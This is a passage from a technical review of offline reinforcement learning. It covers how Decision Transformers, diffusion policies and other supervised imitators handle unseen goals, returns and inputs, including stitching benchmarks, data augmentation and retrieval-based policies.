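Zhou and colleagues also requested a return of 71.8, which is in the data, so the mixture assumption, which concerns requests for returns outside the data, does not apply. Liu and colleagues' result for deterministic problems implies that even an ideal policy, given this request and run in the usual way, could earn at most 71.8. The Decision Transformer's failure to exceed that return can therefore be explained without assuming anything about unseen contexts.

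### Generating the missing trajectories

The model-based method in the last row of the table runs a memoryless imitator in simulation, using a learned dynamics model to predict each next state and reward. It keeps only the trajectories whose predicted return exceeds the best recorded return.

Neither model receives information about how the ball reached its current position, so a simulated ball that arrives at M by the short route can continue along the last leg of the detour. The final, return-conditioned policy trains only on the surviving trajectories, and the operator requests the highest return among them.

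The three-state problem behind Theorem 3 shows the effect. The imitator takes each action half the time, so a quarter of the simulated trajectories take $a_2$ twice. Only these are kept, because only they have a predicted return above 1. The final training set then pairs $a_2$ with a return of 2 at $s_1$ and with a return of 1 at $s_2$, so the operator's request for 2 now appears in the training data. If the best path needed the right choice at ten junctions, each with probability 1/2, about one simulated trajectory in 1,000 would be kept.

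In the maze, Zhou and colleagues also trained other policies on the surviving trajectories. A Decision Transformer scored 79.8, up from 57.2 on the original data. Plain cloning, which does not condition on return, scored 83.0, so most of the improvement came from the new trajectories rather than from return conditioning. Conservative Q-Learning scored only 49.0.

The method depends on an accurate simulation. On a robot pick-and-place task, replacing the transformer dynamics model with an ensemble of simpler networks reduced the success rate from 48% to zero. Selecting trajectories by predicted return also favours those whose return the simulation overestimates. Zhou and colleagues name random environments as an open problem. Even in the maze, the score of 91.5 is well below 137.9, the best return in a second dataset that includes the direct route.

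### Robot tasks recorded in halves

The same paper includes three simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with two phases. In one, the arm must open a drawer and then take out an object. Some recorded trajectories contain only the first phase, and the rest start with the first phase already complete. The return is 1 if the arm completes the second phase and 0 otherwise.

The table gives success rates. Its second column is the product of the two phases' approximate success rates in the data, which is roughly what a policy would achieve if it copied each phase at its recorded rate and joined them perfectly.

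| Task | Recorded rates multiplied | Decision Transformer | Memoryless imitator | Conservative Q-Learning | Model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 0.36 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Closed drawer | 0.42 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Blocked drawer | 0.54 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the Decision Transformer's zero scores to the lack of expert trajectories. But the memoryless imitator, which is also a supervised policy, had no complete trajectories either, and on the two drawer tasks it did about as well as expected if it joined recorded trajectories perfectly. Supervised training alone therefore cannot explain the zero scores.

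The two policies differ in several ways, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. The imitator receives only the current state, while the Decision Transformer receives 20 steps of history and a return. The imitator is also a diffusion policy, which can represent several distinct actions in the same state, while the standard Decision Transformer for continuous control outputs a single action and is trained with squared error.

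Unlike the maze, these tasks involve an unseen request, because every trajectory that starts with the first phase has a return of 0 and the operator requests 1. Under the mixture assumption, the policy would complete the first phase at its recorded success rate, then mix trajectories that stop there with trajectories that go on to the second phase. Any substantial weight on those that go on should produce some successes, but the Decision Transformer had none. It may have given them almost no weight, or averaging actions may have ruined its control of the arm.

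### States and goals that never appear together

Ghugare and colleagues note that people use "stitching" for several abilities, including finding rare short routes and improving on the policies that collected the data. They study one, which they call combinatorial generalisation, the ability to reach a goal from a state when both appear in the data but never in the same trajectory.

They define it by comparing two ways of sampling. To record a trajectory, a data collector picks one policy $\beta_h$ and follows it to the end. Behaviour cloning on the pooled data, without the label $h$, instead produces

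$$\beta(a\mid s)=\sum_h \beta_h(a\mid s)\,p(h\mid s)$$

which in effect picks a policy afresh in every state. In their five-state example, the pooled policy goes from state 2 to state 4 half the time, by changing routes at state 3, although no recorded trajectory does so. The measure of generalisation is the difference between success on state-goal pairs sampled from the pooled policy and success on pairs sampled from single trajectories.

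The maze datasets in D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, were designed to test stitching. Using this definition, Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs already occurred within single trajectories. The recorded direction of travel also depended largely on location. In the top corridor of one maze, for example, the agent always moved right, so a policy could often choose well there without using the goal. High scores on these datasets were therefore not evidence that a policy could stitch.

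Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in the same mazes, for both a rolling ball and a four-legged robot. Each data-collecting policy travelled between random starts and goals within its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. The test journeys went from one region to another. The Decision Transformer, adapted to take a goal instead of a return, performed poorly on these journeys, as did RvS, a simpler network trained in the same way.

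Increasing the ball-maze data from one million to ten million transitions barely improved the Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect. One would expect both results if the problem is the missing pairs rather than noise or a lack of capacity. The test of model size was limited, though, because the original network had only three layers.

### Adding goals from other trajectories

Since the data lack certain pairs, Ghugare and colleagues create them. Their method, temporal data augmentation, begins by grouping similar states with a standard clustering algorithm. A training example consists of a state $s$, the recorded action $a$ and a goal $g$ that the agent reached later. Half the time, the program replaces $g$ as follows:

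1. It picks a state $w$ from the same cluster as $g$, usually from another trajectory.
2. It picks a state $\tilde g$ that comes after $w$ in that trajectory.
3. It trains the policy to take the original action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $\tilde g$.

In the five-state example, one recorded trajectory leads from state 2 to goal 3, and the other leads from 3 to 4. The program can therefore pair state 2 with goal 4 and label the pair with the action that leads from 2 to 3. The loss now covers that pair, so the policy no longer has to generalise to it.

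The augmentation improved RvS on five of the six mazes. On the image-based tasks, it improved RvS on all four and the Decision Transformer on three. One image task conditions on return instead of a goal. In that task, each data-collecting policy picks up one of two keys, for a return of 1, and the operator then requests a return of 2. Across all ten environments, the augmentation raised performance by a factor of up to 2.5.

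Ghugare and colleagues prove that one round of augmentation approximates the goals an agent could reach by switching between data-collecting policies once, if nearby states lead to similar futures. This condition fails at walls, because two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together but a ball cannot pass between them. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that a Decision Transformer trained with this augmentation often produced paths that crossed walls.

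### Conditioning on the best recorded value

Lei and colleagues keep the recorded goals unchanged and give the policy another input, an estimate $Q(s,a,g)$ of the probability of later reaching $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. During training, the policy learns which action went with each value. At run time, it receives a prediction of the highest value that the data support for the current state and goal, so the operator no longer has to choose a value to request.

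To predict that highest value, they use expectile regression, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\,\big|m-\mathbf 1(Q<\hat Q)\big|\,(Q-\hat Q)^2\Big]$$

If two recorded actions are equally common and have values of 0 and 0.5, the best prediction is $0.5m$. This is 0.25, the ordinary average, when $m=0.5$, and 0.495 when $m=0.99$. As $m$ approaches 1, the prediction approaches the highest recorded value.

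The method improved RvS and the Decision Transformer on Ghugare and colleagues' mazes. Lei and colleagues also adapted it to return conditioning and tested it on six D4RL datasets of a four-legged robot in mazes, each with a maximum score of 100.

| Method | Two small mazes | Four medium and large mazes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 125.0 | 1.3 | 126.3 |
| Reinformer (conditions on the highest predicted return) | 150.2 | 24.6 | 174.8 |
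| Q-conditioned maximisation | 147.3 | 169.1 | 316.4 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 148.6 | 222.6 | 371.2 |
| Implicit Q-Learning | 163.5 | 268.5 | 432.0 |

Asking for a high return that the data support helps only a little on the larger mazes, but replacing returns with value estimates helps much more. In sample paths from one of the medium mazes, *QHyer* (2026), a later model that also conditions on values, reached the goal where a Decision Transformer wandered off.

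It is less clear why the value estimates make stitching possible. In Lei and colleagues' example, one recorded trajectory goes from $s_0$ through $s_2$ to $s_3$, and another goes from $s_1$ through $s_2$ to the goal. They give the first action at $s_0$ a probability of 1/2 of reaching the goal, which is correct for a memoryless policy that chooses afresh at $s_2$. But their estimator learns from goals reached within the same trajectory, and no trajectory from $s_0$ reaches this goal, so estimating the probability from counts would give zero. The method can therefore stitch in this example only if the value network generalises across trajectories.

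### Exact and generalised stitching

Bortkiewicz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test by what the training data contain. In a test with no stitching, the policy gets new start and goal pairs of the same kind as in training. In exact stitching, the data contain one path from the start to a waypoint and another from that waypoint to the goal. In generalised stitching, the two recorded paths do not meet, so the learner must also treat different states as related.

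The experiments also separate closed tests, which a policy can solve without leaving the states in the training data, from open tests, where efficient solutions tend to leave them. A policy can fail an open test because it does not recognise a new state, even if it has learned how to combine the recorded trajectories.

In the exact test on the box-moving grid, the agent trains on moving boxes to target positions in an adjacent quarter of the board, then is tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a deep Q-network, which uses temporal-difference learning, succeeded almost every time. Two Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the outcomes of complete runs, did much worse in the test than in training.

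The test became more open as the number of boxes grew, because an agent could carry one box to the final quarter while others were still on the way, an arrangement absent from training. Only the deep Q-network had any success with more boxes, and its success rate fell to 0% with four.

The generalised test is closed. Some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do in the test. With three boxes, two of which the agent had to move in training, most methods of both types succeeded almost as often in the test as in training. One exception was the Monte Carlo version of the deep Q-network, which probably explored too little. With four boxes, contrastive reinforcement learning, a Monte Carlo method, still did well in the test after moving only three in training.

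Bortkiewicz and colleagues then replaced a value network with two hidden layers of 256 units with one that had eight layers of 1,024 units. This affected the gap more than the choice between temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning did. A special architecture for measuring distances between states made the results worse.

These results do not transfer directly to cross-entropy imitators, because the agents learned value estimates from their own attempts. Over 500 million transitions, they could discover and correct mistakes. An exploring agent might lift a box off its target during training, and its data could then contain some of the supposedly unseen pairs. Bortkiewicz and colleagues did not test a separately trained policy network.

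Contrastive reinforcement learning did very well on the grid, but it has given mixed results when it cannot collect its own data. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 4% success on four ball mazes that require stitching, but 56% on two image-based mazes.

### Newer tests of supervised policies

Lawson and colleagues use the stitching tasks of OGBench, a benchmark for policies that are given a goal to reach. Each recorded trajectory in the ball mazes crosses at most four cells, while the tests require crossing the whole maze. Plain goal-conditioned cloning succeeded 31% of the time.

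Their remedy is again to train on new goals, but a generative model supplies them. The model predicts a random future state, usually many steps ahead. If $M(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution of such states after action $a$ in state $s$, it satisfies

$$M(\cdot\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[M(\cdot\mid s',a')\big]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the next state, $s'$ is that state and $a'$ the next action. With probability $1-\gamma$ the sample is the next state, and otherwise it comes from the model's own prediction at $s'$. That prediction reflects every trajectory that passes near $s'$, so the samples can include states that no single recorded trajectory reaches from $s$. Temporal-difference learning thus does the stitching before the policy is trained.

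The best version combines this rule with recorded future states over shorter distances. The table gives success rates in percent. In the teleport maze, some cells send the ball to a random exit.

| Source of extra goals | Medium | Large | Giant | Teleport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 26 | 0 | 44 | 31 |
| Model trained only on recorded futures | 70 | 28 | 0 | 48 | 37 |
| Simulation one step at a time | 94 | 51 | 0 | 40 | 46 |
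| Temporal-difference model | 96 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Temporal-difference model with recorded futures | 99 | 97 | 54 | 66 | 79 |

Generating more goals of the recorded kind helped little. Step-by-step simulation, which resembles Zhou and colleagues' method, worked in the medium maze but failed in the giant one, where prediction errors build up over more steps. Ghugare and colleagues' clustering method averaged 50%.

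Lawson and colleagues also compared two kinds of data for robot manipulation. Cloning succeeded 44% of the time with long, unstructured recordings, but only 13% when each trajectory contained a single action, such as one button press. Their method raised success on the single-action data to 52%. All these policies use flow matching, a squared-error method for generating continuous actions, so the results are evidence about supervised imitation in general rather than about cross-entropy.

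Changing the network's internal representations can also help, without new goals. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) added an objective that trains the network to predict its own representations of later states. On OGBench, cloning with this objective had the best average score of the methods compared. The paper attributes the usual lack of stitching to the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some solutions that fit the data rather than others.

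Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, found that large pretrained robot policies, too, often did well on demonstrated combinations but struggled with new ones. These policies turn camera images and written instructions into actions. A typical training set shows a robot putting a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, and the test asks for the yellow cube on the green plate.

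One cause they identify is a vision shortcut. The camera image in the demonstrations often reveals the task, so the model can fit the data while making little use of the instruction. Given a new instruction in a familiar scene, it may carry out the old task. Their training method pairs recorded images with new instructions and uses demonstrations of the required skill as supervision. This improved success on new combinations in all three models tested.

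A small pilot in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested whether robots could place a bookmark and then a pen on the same open book. The training data included placing a bookmark on a book, but never a pen. Two trained robot policies each failed all ten attempts. In some they placed the bookmark and stopped, and in others they went straight for the pen. A general-purpose AI agent that controlled the robot directly succeeded in all ten attempts without a demonstration. This comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, because the agent had entirely different training. Ten failures in ten attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

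There is still little direct evidence on how scale affects supervised policies. *Patch Policy* (2026) reports that larger imitation policies are better at pushing an object into place, but this was the task they were trained on. *Vintix II* (2026), which describes a model trained on many control tasks, calls for comprehensive studies of how such models scale and notes that its own model had less than one token of training data per parameter. Among the studies here, only Ghugare and colleagues tested supervised policies of different sizes on unseen combinations. They did so by adding layers to a network that was tiny by current standards.

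### What the results imply about unseen pairs

The mixture assumption makes a definite prediction in some small experiments by Ghugare and colleagues. In the first, a Decision Transformer has to travel from state 1 to state 4, a pair absent from the data. All recorded trajectories go up from state 1, so any mixture of the policies recorded there must also go up, which is the right choice.

Only three of ten training runs produced a policy that did so. The other seven went right, because the agent always goes right in the training data when its goal is state 4. These failed policies ignored the state when the goal was state 4, while the successful ones ignored the goal when in state 1. The researchers confirmed this by changing the ignored input and checking that the output stayed the same. The stated training objective is the log probability of the recorded action, which is cross-entropy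 for two discrete actions.

This result contradicts the requirement that only trajectories ending in the same state can influence the policy. The seven failed runs applied a pattern from other states and chose the wrong action. The shared-slope model in the three-state problem also applies a pattern from other states, although there it leads to the best action. The result also rules out any rule that depends only on the dataset, because ten runs with the same data gave two different answers.

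A second problem, with seven states, has only one shortcut that fits the data, and it leads to the right action, so all ten runs succeeded. The team then made the data-collecting policies random at the starting states of both problems, so that the right action there depended on the goal, and all 20 runs failed. If the trained policies sampled their actions, an even mixture of the recorded actions would probably have succeeded in some of these runs.

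Copying the nearest recorded context better describes several failures, including those of the robots that repeat a familiar task in a familiar scene. But this description predicts little until we know which inputs most affect the network's output. State 1 with goal 4 resembles some recorded contexts in its state and others in its goal, and the network's random initialization determined which resemblance mattered.

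The results give some support to the idea that a short context helps. The memoryless imitator joined the halves of the drawer tasks, and another memoryless imitator generated the simulated trajectories in the maze. But a short context helps only when the current state is enough to choose the action. RvS also uses no history, and it did poorly in the mazes because the pair of current state and goal was new.

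## Probing trained policies on unfamiliar inputs

A benchmark score combines hundreds of decisions, so it rarely shows how a policy treated any one unfamiliar context. A more direct test is to replace part of a trained policy's input with something absent from its training data and examine the resulting actions or returns. Researchers have done this with requested returns, histories and camera images. The results help us choose between the assumptions compared on the three-state problem, such as that the policy mixes recorded policies, copies the nearest recorded context or extends a trend across returns.

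Most of the policies in these tests output continuous actions and were trained with squared error or a denoising loss. The tests therefore provide evidence about how networks generalise, but little about cross-entropy itself.

### Returns above the data

Chen and colleagues requested a wide range of returns from trained Decision Transformers and recorded what the models earned. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. They matched almost perfectly on the Atari game Pong and on two simulated locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, another Atari game, the model earned more than the best return in its dataset when the requested return was high enough. Chen and colleagues describe this as extrapolation.

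The Atari models train with cross-entropy, so Seaquest is one of the few direct tests of that loss with an out-of-range request. The result is compatible with the mixture assumption, which allows a policy to beat every recorded trajectory, as in the three-state problem. It is harder to explain if the model copies one whole recorded game, unless chance events in the game raised the score.

Requesting a high return might work simply by making the model imitate the best recorded trajectories. To test this, Chen and colleagues cloned only the top 10% of the data, ranked by return. On continuous control, the cloned policy averaged 56.7, about the same as the Decision Transformer's 56.1. On Atari, where they consider the data scarce, it did far worse, scoring 28.5 on Breakout against the Decision Transformer's 267.5. The Decision Transformer had evidently learned something useful from the lower-scoring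 games, though this comparison doesn't show how that affected its behavior when the requested return was outside the range of the training data.

Later tests found that some policies perform badly when asked for high returns. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, the simpler return-conditioned network, on three datasets from a simulated two-legged walker. When trained on the two better datasets, RvS coped with requests for returns above those recorded. When it was trained on the poorest, where most trajectories had low returns, its performance dropped quickly once the requested return passed a certain point. The Decision Transformer remained stable on all three.

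Ordinary benchmark scores don't show this difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that RvS matches the Decision Transformer on most D4RL locomotion datasets with far fewer parameters. But the original RvS experiments tuned the requested return for each environment. When Nguyen and colleagues instead requested an expert's return in every environment, RvS scored −0.4 on one HalfCheetah dataset, about what random actions score, while the Decision Transformer scored 34.5.

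The Decision Transformer may be stable because it can ignore the requested return. It receives returns and states as separate tokens, and its attention layers can give the return tokens little weight when predicting an action. To test this explanation, each state and its return were joined into a single token. The modified model's performance depended strongly on the requested return and fell quickly when that return was out of range. All these models train with squared error, so the loss cannot explain the difference.

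The modified model could still have learned not to use the return, since the layer that reads the joint token can give the return a weight of zero. The experiment shows that training did not produce that solution. As in the three-state problem, the way a model receives the return affects how it generalises.

RvS also represents the requested return differently from the Decision Transformer. Its input is the return still to be earned divided by the number of steps left, which can grow very large if the policy falls behind. Suppose an operator requests 5,000 over 1,000 steps and the policy earns 3 per step. The input starts at 5, reaches 7 halfway through and 23 with 100 steps left, while the Decision Transformer's return-to-go falls from 5,000 to 2,300. Part of RvS's collapse may therefore come from how it represents the request, although this would not explain the failure of the joint-token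 model.

A Decision Transformer that stops responding to requested returns above the recorded range behaves much as the mixture assumption predicts. But Nguyen and colleagues measured returns, not action probabilities, and two quite different policies can earn the same return. If the model ignores these requests, the operator also can no longer use them to ask for better behaviour. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) treats the weak influence of returns-to-go as a defect and changes the architecture to bring achieved returns closer to the requested ones.

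To make RvS stable, Nguyen and colleagues added unseen requests to its training. For trajectories in the top 5% by return, they raised every return-to-go by a random amount, large enough that the starting return-to-go matched or exceeded the highest return in the dataset, and still trained the policy to take the recorded action. They also gave more weight to high-return trajectories. Together, these changes raised RvS's average score across nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5.

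If we applied this training, with cross-entropy and an increase of 1, to both trajectories in the three-state problem, a return of 2 at $s_1$ would appear once with $a_1$ and once with $a_2$. The even split that the mixture assumption predicts would then minimise the loss. This training can therefore produce the assumed behaviour, but without it the behaviour depends on the architecture.

### Actions absent from the data

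A request can also fail because the best action never appears in the data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, tested this with a single state and an action $a$ that earns

$$r(a)=1-a^2$$

The best action is zero, but the data contain only actions with $|a|>0.5$, so no recorded reward reaches 0.75. The Decision Transformer did not find the better actions, even when a predicted return replaced the operator's request.

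The mixture assumption predicts the same failure, because if every recorded policy gives an action almost no probability, so does any weighted mixture of them. But the result of this kind of test depends on the training loss. If positive and negative actions were equally common, a policy trained with squared error could output their mean, which happens to be the best action. Training with cross-entropy on separate action bins would not help in this way, because it lowers the probability of the middle bins in every recorded context.

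Two methods did find the missing actions, and both used a critic, a network that predicts the value of an action. In the method that Lin and colleagues propose, the Decision Transformer suggests an action and the program moves it repeatedly in the direction that raises the critic's prediction:

$$a^{i+1}=a^i+\eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a^i)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. If the critic has learned the reward exactly, the gradient is $-2a$, so with $\eta=0.1$ each step shrinks the action by a fifth. Ten steps reduce the action from 0.5 to about 0.05 and raise the reward from 0.75 to 0.997.

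This moves the extrapolation from the policy to the critic, which was also trained without any actions between −0.5 and 0.5. It works here because the reward is smooth and a small network extends it correctly across the gap. A reward that dropped sharply near zero would produce the same data, and the method would then choose a bad action. Lin and colleagues argue that most practical rewards are smooth. On the D4RL datasets they tested, the method improved a stronger return-conditioned model everywhere except in the largest ball maze.

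### Histories that the model produces itself

Even when a request is reasonable, small errors can compound during a rollout and lead to unfamiliar contexts. In *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this drift as it happens.

They use prediction error as a sign that a context is unfamiliar. A separate network, the probe, receives the Decision Transformer's context and the chosen action, and predicts the next state. It learns from recorded trajectories and stays fixed during the test. If the state has $d$ coordinates, the average error over the last ten steps is

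$$S_t=\frac{1}{10\,d}\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\lVert\hat s_{j+1}-s_{j+1}\rVert^2$$

Averaging keeps a single surprising transition from triggering an alarm. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this average on held-out recorded trajectories, so about 5% of the averages from genuine histories exceed it.

In a medium-sized ball maze, the median error of an ordinary Decision Transformer rose above the threshold and stayed there for long stretches. Violations became more common as the episode went on and made up 45% of steps over whole runs. On nine locomotion datasets, they made up between 12% and 31% of steps.

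Gautam and colleagues state that persistent error comes before the loss of return, which would make it a useful warning. They show that error rises and persists in the ordinary Decision Transformer, but they don't compare when this happens with when return falls. In a typical run comparing ways of choosing the context, returns stayed close together early on and separated only after the methods had begun to choose different context lengths, which gives the claim some indirect support.

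The probe also cannot separate the effect of an unfamiliar history from that of an unfamiliar state. For example, if the ball is pressed against a wall that the recorded runs avoid, the prediction error could rise even if the network received no history. One way to isolate the effect of history is to shorten it while keeping the current state the same, as their method does.

For this, they train a new Decision Transformer that predicts next states itself and learns partly from a critic. At each step, it proposes one action from each of four contexts: the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The program discards contexts whose recent prediction error exceeds the threshold, then picks the remaining action that the critic rates highest. If no context passes, it uses the action from the shortest one.

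The table gives the results in two ball mazes. The last four rows use the same trained model and differ only in how the program chooses the context. Violations are the percentage of steps at which the chosen context exceeded the threshold.

| Policy | Medium maze: score | Medium maze: violations | Small maze: score | Small maze: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Decision Transformer | 8.7 | 45.2 | 33.0 | 38.6 |
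| New model, all 20 steps | 56.3 | 30.1 | 85.9 | 25.7 |
| Shortest context after a violation | 58.2 | 11.5 | 83.2 | 9.8 |
| Critic chooses from all four contexts | 60.1 | 28.7 | 87.1 | 24.1 |
| Critic chooses from trusted contexts | 68.6 | 8.6 | 91.3 | 7.9 |

Some of the drop in violations is expected because the program selects contexts with low recent error, so the score is a more independent measure. Filtering the contexts before the critic chooses raised the score by 8.5 points in the medium maze and 4.2 in the small one. Most of the improvement over the ordinary Decision Transformer came from the changes to training. On the other tasks, filtering usually helped only a little, and on three datasets the critic did slightly better without it.

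Lower prediction error does not reliably lead to higher returns. Switching to the shortest context after every violation more than halved the violation rate on most datasets but usually lowered the score, so the discarded history must contain useful information. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in Atari models trained with cross-entropy. Reducing the context to a single step cut the Breakout score from 267.5 to 73.9 and the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which of the recorded policies to imitate.

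Both effects occur in the three-state problem, where history improves prediction on the data but makes the context at $s_2$ unfamiliar after a request for 2. Gautam and colleagues' rule is meant to keep history as long as it helps. Their models use squared error for actions, so the results don't show how the probabilities of a model trained with cross-entropy would change as its context becomes less like the training data.

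### Replaying a recorded action sequence

With images, researchers can compare the output directly with individual demonstrations. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, did this with a robot arm that learned to grasp a cup. Its diffusion policy starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a sequence of actions, guided by the current camera images. They trained the policy on 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position. The positions were evenly spaced across the workspace, except for a square in the middle that was left out.

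They then placed the cup between training positions, moved it slowly through the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. In other tests, they left the cup in a training position but added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

To measure copying, they compared each output $\tau$ with the closest recorded action sequence $\tau_1$ and the second closest $\tau_2$. If $d$ is the average distance between matched points on two sequences, the similarity score is

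$$\mathcal S=1-\frac{d(\tau,\tau_1)}{d(\tau_1,\tau_2)}$$

An exact replay scores 1, and an output halfway between the two closest recordings scores 0.5. Blending more recordings can give a lower score. For example, the average of four recordings at the corners of a square scores about 0.29.

In the familiar scenes, the score was close to 1. When He and colleagues placed the cup between training positions, the policy closely followed the sequence for one of the neighbouring positions instead of blending them. With the strange images, it fell back on one or two recorded sequences, and even a picture of a cat or a dog produced a sequence very close to a demonstration.

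The score measures resemblance, not success, so the robot can score high even if it reaches for the wrong place. The input in the cat and dog tests was also not entirely unfamiliar, because the policy had a second camera on the robot's wrist that may still have provided useful information.

These results are evidence that the policy retrieves one sequence rather than averaging several. They don't rule out mixing as Zhou and colleagues define it, which is mixing probabilities, not movements. A policy that replayed one of two recorded sequences at random would be a mixture in this sense, and every run would score 1. To distinguish such a mixture from pure retrieval, an experimenter would have to present the same image many times and count how often each sequence appears. He and colleagues attribute what variety they see to slight randomness in which sequence the policy recalls.

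The tests also fall outside the mixture assumption's conditions. Zhou and colleagues allow weight only on recorded trajectories that end in the same state as the test trajectory, and no demonstration ends with a cat in front of the fixed camera. The nearest-context rule applies only if "nearest" refers to the network's own representation of the images, and that representation can't be determined from the dataset.

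If the diffusion policy retrieves sequences, an explicit lookup table should work about as well. He et al. built one. They trained an image encoder to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same scene, then stored its output for every recorded frame. At run time, the program finds the stored frame most similar to the current one and plays back the actions that followed it. If no stored frame is similar enough, it flags the scene as unfamiliar.

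| Policy | Success with cups in training positions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 2.65 |
| Lookup table with a learned encoder | 100% | 0.009 |
| Nearest raw image | 63.3% | 0.09 |

The learned table needs 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy needs 5.3 gigabytes. In seven disturbed scenes, the diffusion policy chose the wrong recorded sequence twice. One version of the table chose the right sequence in five scenes, including those two, and flagged the other two as unfamiliar. The equal success of the table and the diffusion policy shows that this task requires no blending of actions, though it doesn't prove that they work the same way internally. The main success test used cup positions from the training data, where replaying the right demonstration is enough.

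The small dataset probably contributes to the copying. Diffusion policies typically have over 100 million parameters and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations. He and colleagues found that the loss on held-out demonstrations reached its minimum after about 650 training steps, long before the policy could reproduce even the training actions accurately. If training had stopped there, the policy would have memorised less but could not have done the task.

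They expect policies trained on larger datasets to behave differently, and illustrate why with a diffusion model that learns points on a star-shaped curve. With 20 points and about 9.5 million parameters, the model reproduced the training points but did not fill in the curve between them. With 100,000 points, the same kind of model produced the whole star. On an ellipse, the model could interpolate somewhat between neighbouring points that were close together, even with a small dataset. They think robot policies could reach this regime with enough data, but that current datasets are too small. They did not test this on a robot.

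### Adapting the neighbours' actions

Copying the nearest recorded action works badly in tasks that require constant correction. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four simulated locomotion tasks, along with ordinary cloning and two methods that combine the actions of several neighbours. Locally weighted regression combines the actions directly, while DARP, the paper's own method, first uses a network to adapt each one to the current state.

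| Method | Hopper | Ant | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest state's action | 712 | −306 | 419 | −179 |
| Locally weighted regression | 1,704 | 847 | 1,485 | 1,946 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,314 | 2,376 | 2,658 | 1,063 |
| DARP | 3,546 | 4,383 | 4,894 | 5,515 |

DARP receives each neighbour's state $s_i$, its recorded action $a_i$ and its difference from the current state $s$. A network $f$ turns these into a suggested action, and the policy averages the suggestions from $k$ neighbours:

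$$\hat a=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(s_i,\,a_i,\,s_i-s)$$

Suppose a demonstrator always corrects an error $s$ with the action $-2s$. The data contain errors of 1 and 2, with actions −2 and −4, and the current error is 1.5. The correct action is −3, so copying either neighbour is wrong. A network that has learned the rule $f=a_i+2(s_i-s)$, where $s_i$ and $a_i$ are a recorded error and its action, gets −3 from both neighbours. Averaging the recorded actions also gives −3. If the current error were 2.5, the average would still be −3, but the rule would give the correct action, −5, from both neighbours. The method can therefore go beyond the range of the recorded actions if actions keep changing with the state in the same way.

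It also raised success rates in manipulation tasks, from 47% to 72% on a simulated block-stacking task and from 44% to 92% on a real table-assembly task. With images as input, success on the stacking task rose from 44% to 75%. Choosing random neighbours instead of close ones removed much of the benefit, as did leaving out the differences between states. The neighbours' recorded actions mattered less than either.

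To see why the method helped, Pfeifer and colleagues examined six pairs of runs in which cloning failed and DARP succeeded. At the step where the two policies' rewards began to differ clearly, the state was less likely than 99% of the training states, but its differences from nearby recorded states were within the normal range. DARP thus handled a new state by using a familiar kind of difference. The sample is small, the pairs were chosen for their outcomes, and the states were only slightly outside the data.

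These results don't contradict the cup-grasping experiment, because DARP uses a different architecture, designed to adapt actions. Comparing nearest-state copying with ordinary cloning is more informative about what networks learn on their own. Cloning scored far above copying on all four locomotion tasks, so a lookup table based on that measure of distance can't account for its behaviour. A table with a better measure might do better, as one did for cup grasping.

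Retrieval can also supply experience from a task absent from training. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) adds a searchable memory of short trajectory segments to a Decision Transformer. On a new task, the memory starts empty and fills with the agent's own attempts. The model retrieves segments similar to its recent history, along with what happened next, and uses them to predict an action. During training, the team had to limit how similar the retrieved segments could be, because near-duplicates may hinder learning.

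This model trains with cross-entropy in the grid worlds and video games, where actions are discrete. In the grid worlds, it clearly outperformed earlier methods while using a context of 50 steps, whereas they needed hundreds or thousands. In video games and robot simulations, it did somewhat better than the other methods on new tasks, but none of the methods improved from one attempt to the next. Access to relevant trajectories was therefore not enough for the model to improve with repeated attempts in these complex environments.

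### Small disturbances and large robot models

Pan and colleagues looked for blending at points where a robot could reasonably do either of two things. In one task, a robot pushing a T-shaped block can go around either side from a symmetrical position. They sampled many actions from a flow policy, a close relative of the diffusion policy, at this position and at ambiguous points in two other tasks. At each point, the samples formed a single cluster, and in the pushing task they all went to one side. This resembles retrieval more than an even mixture of both options.

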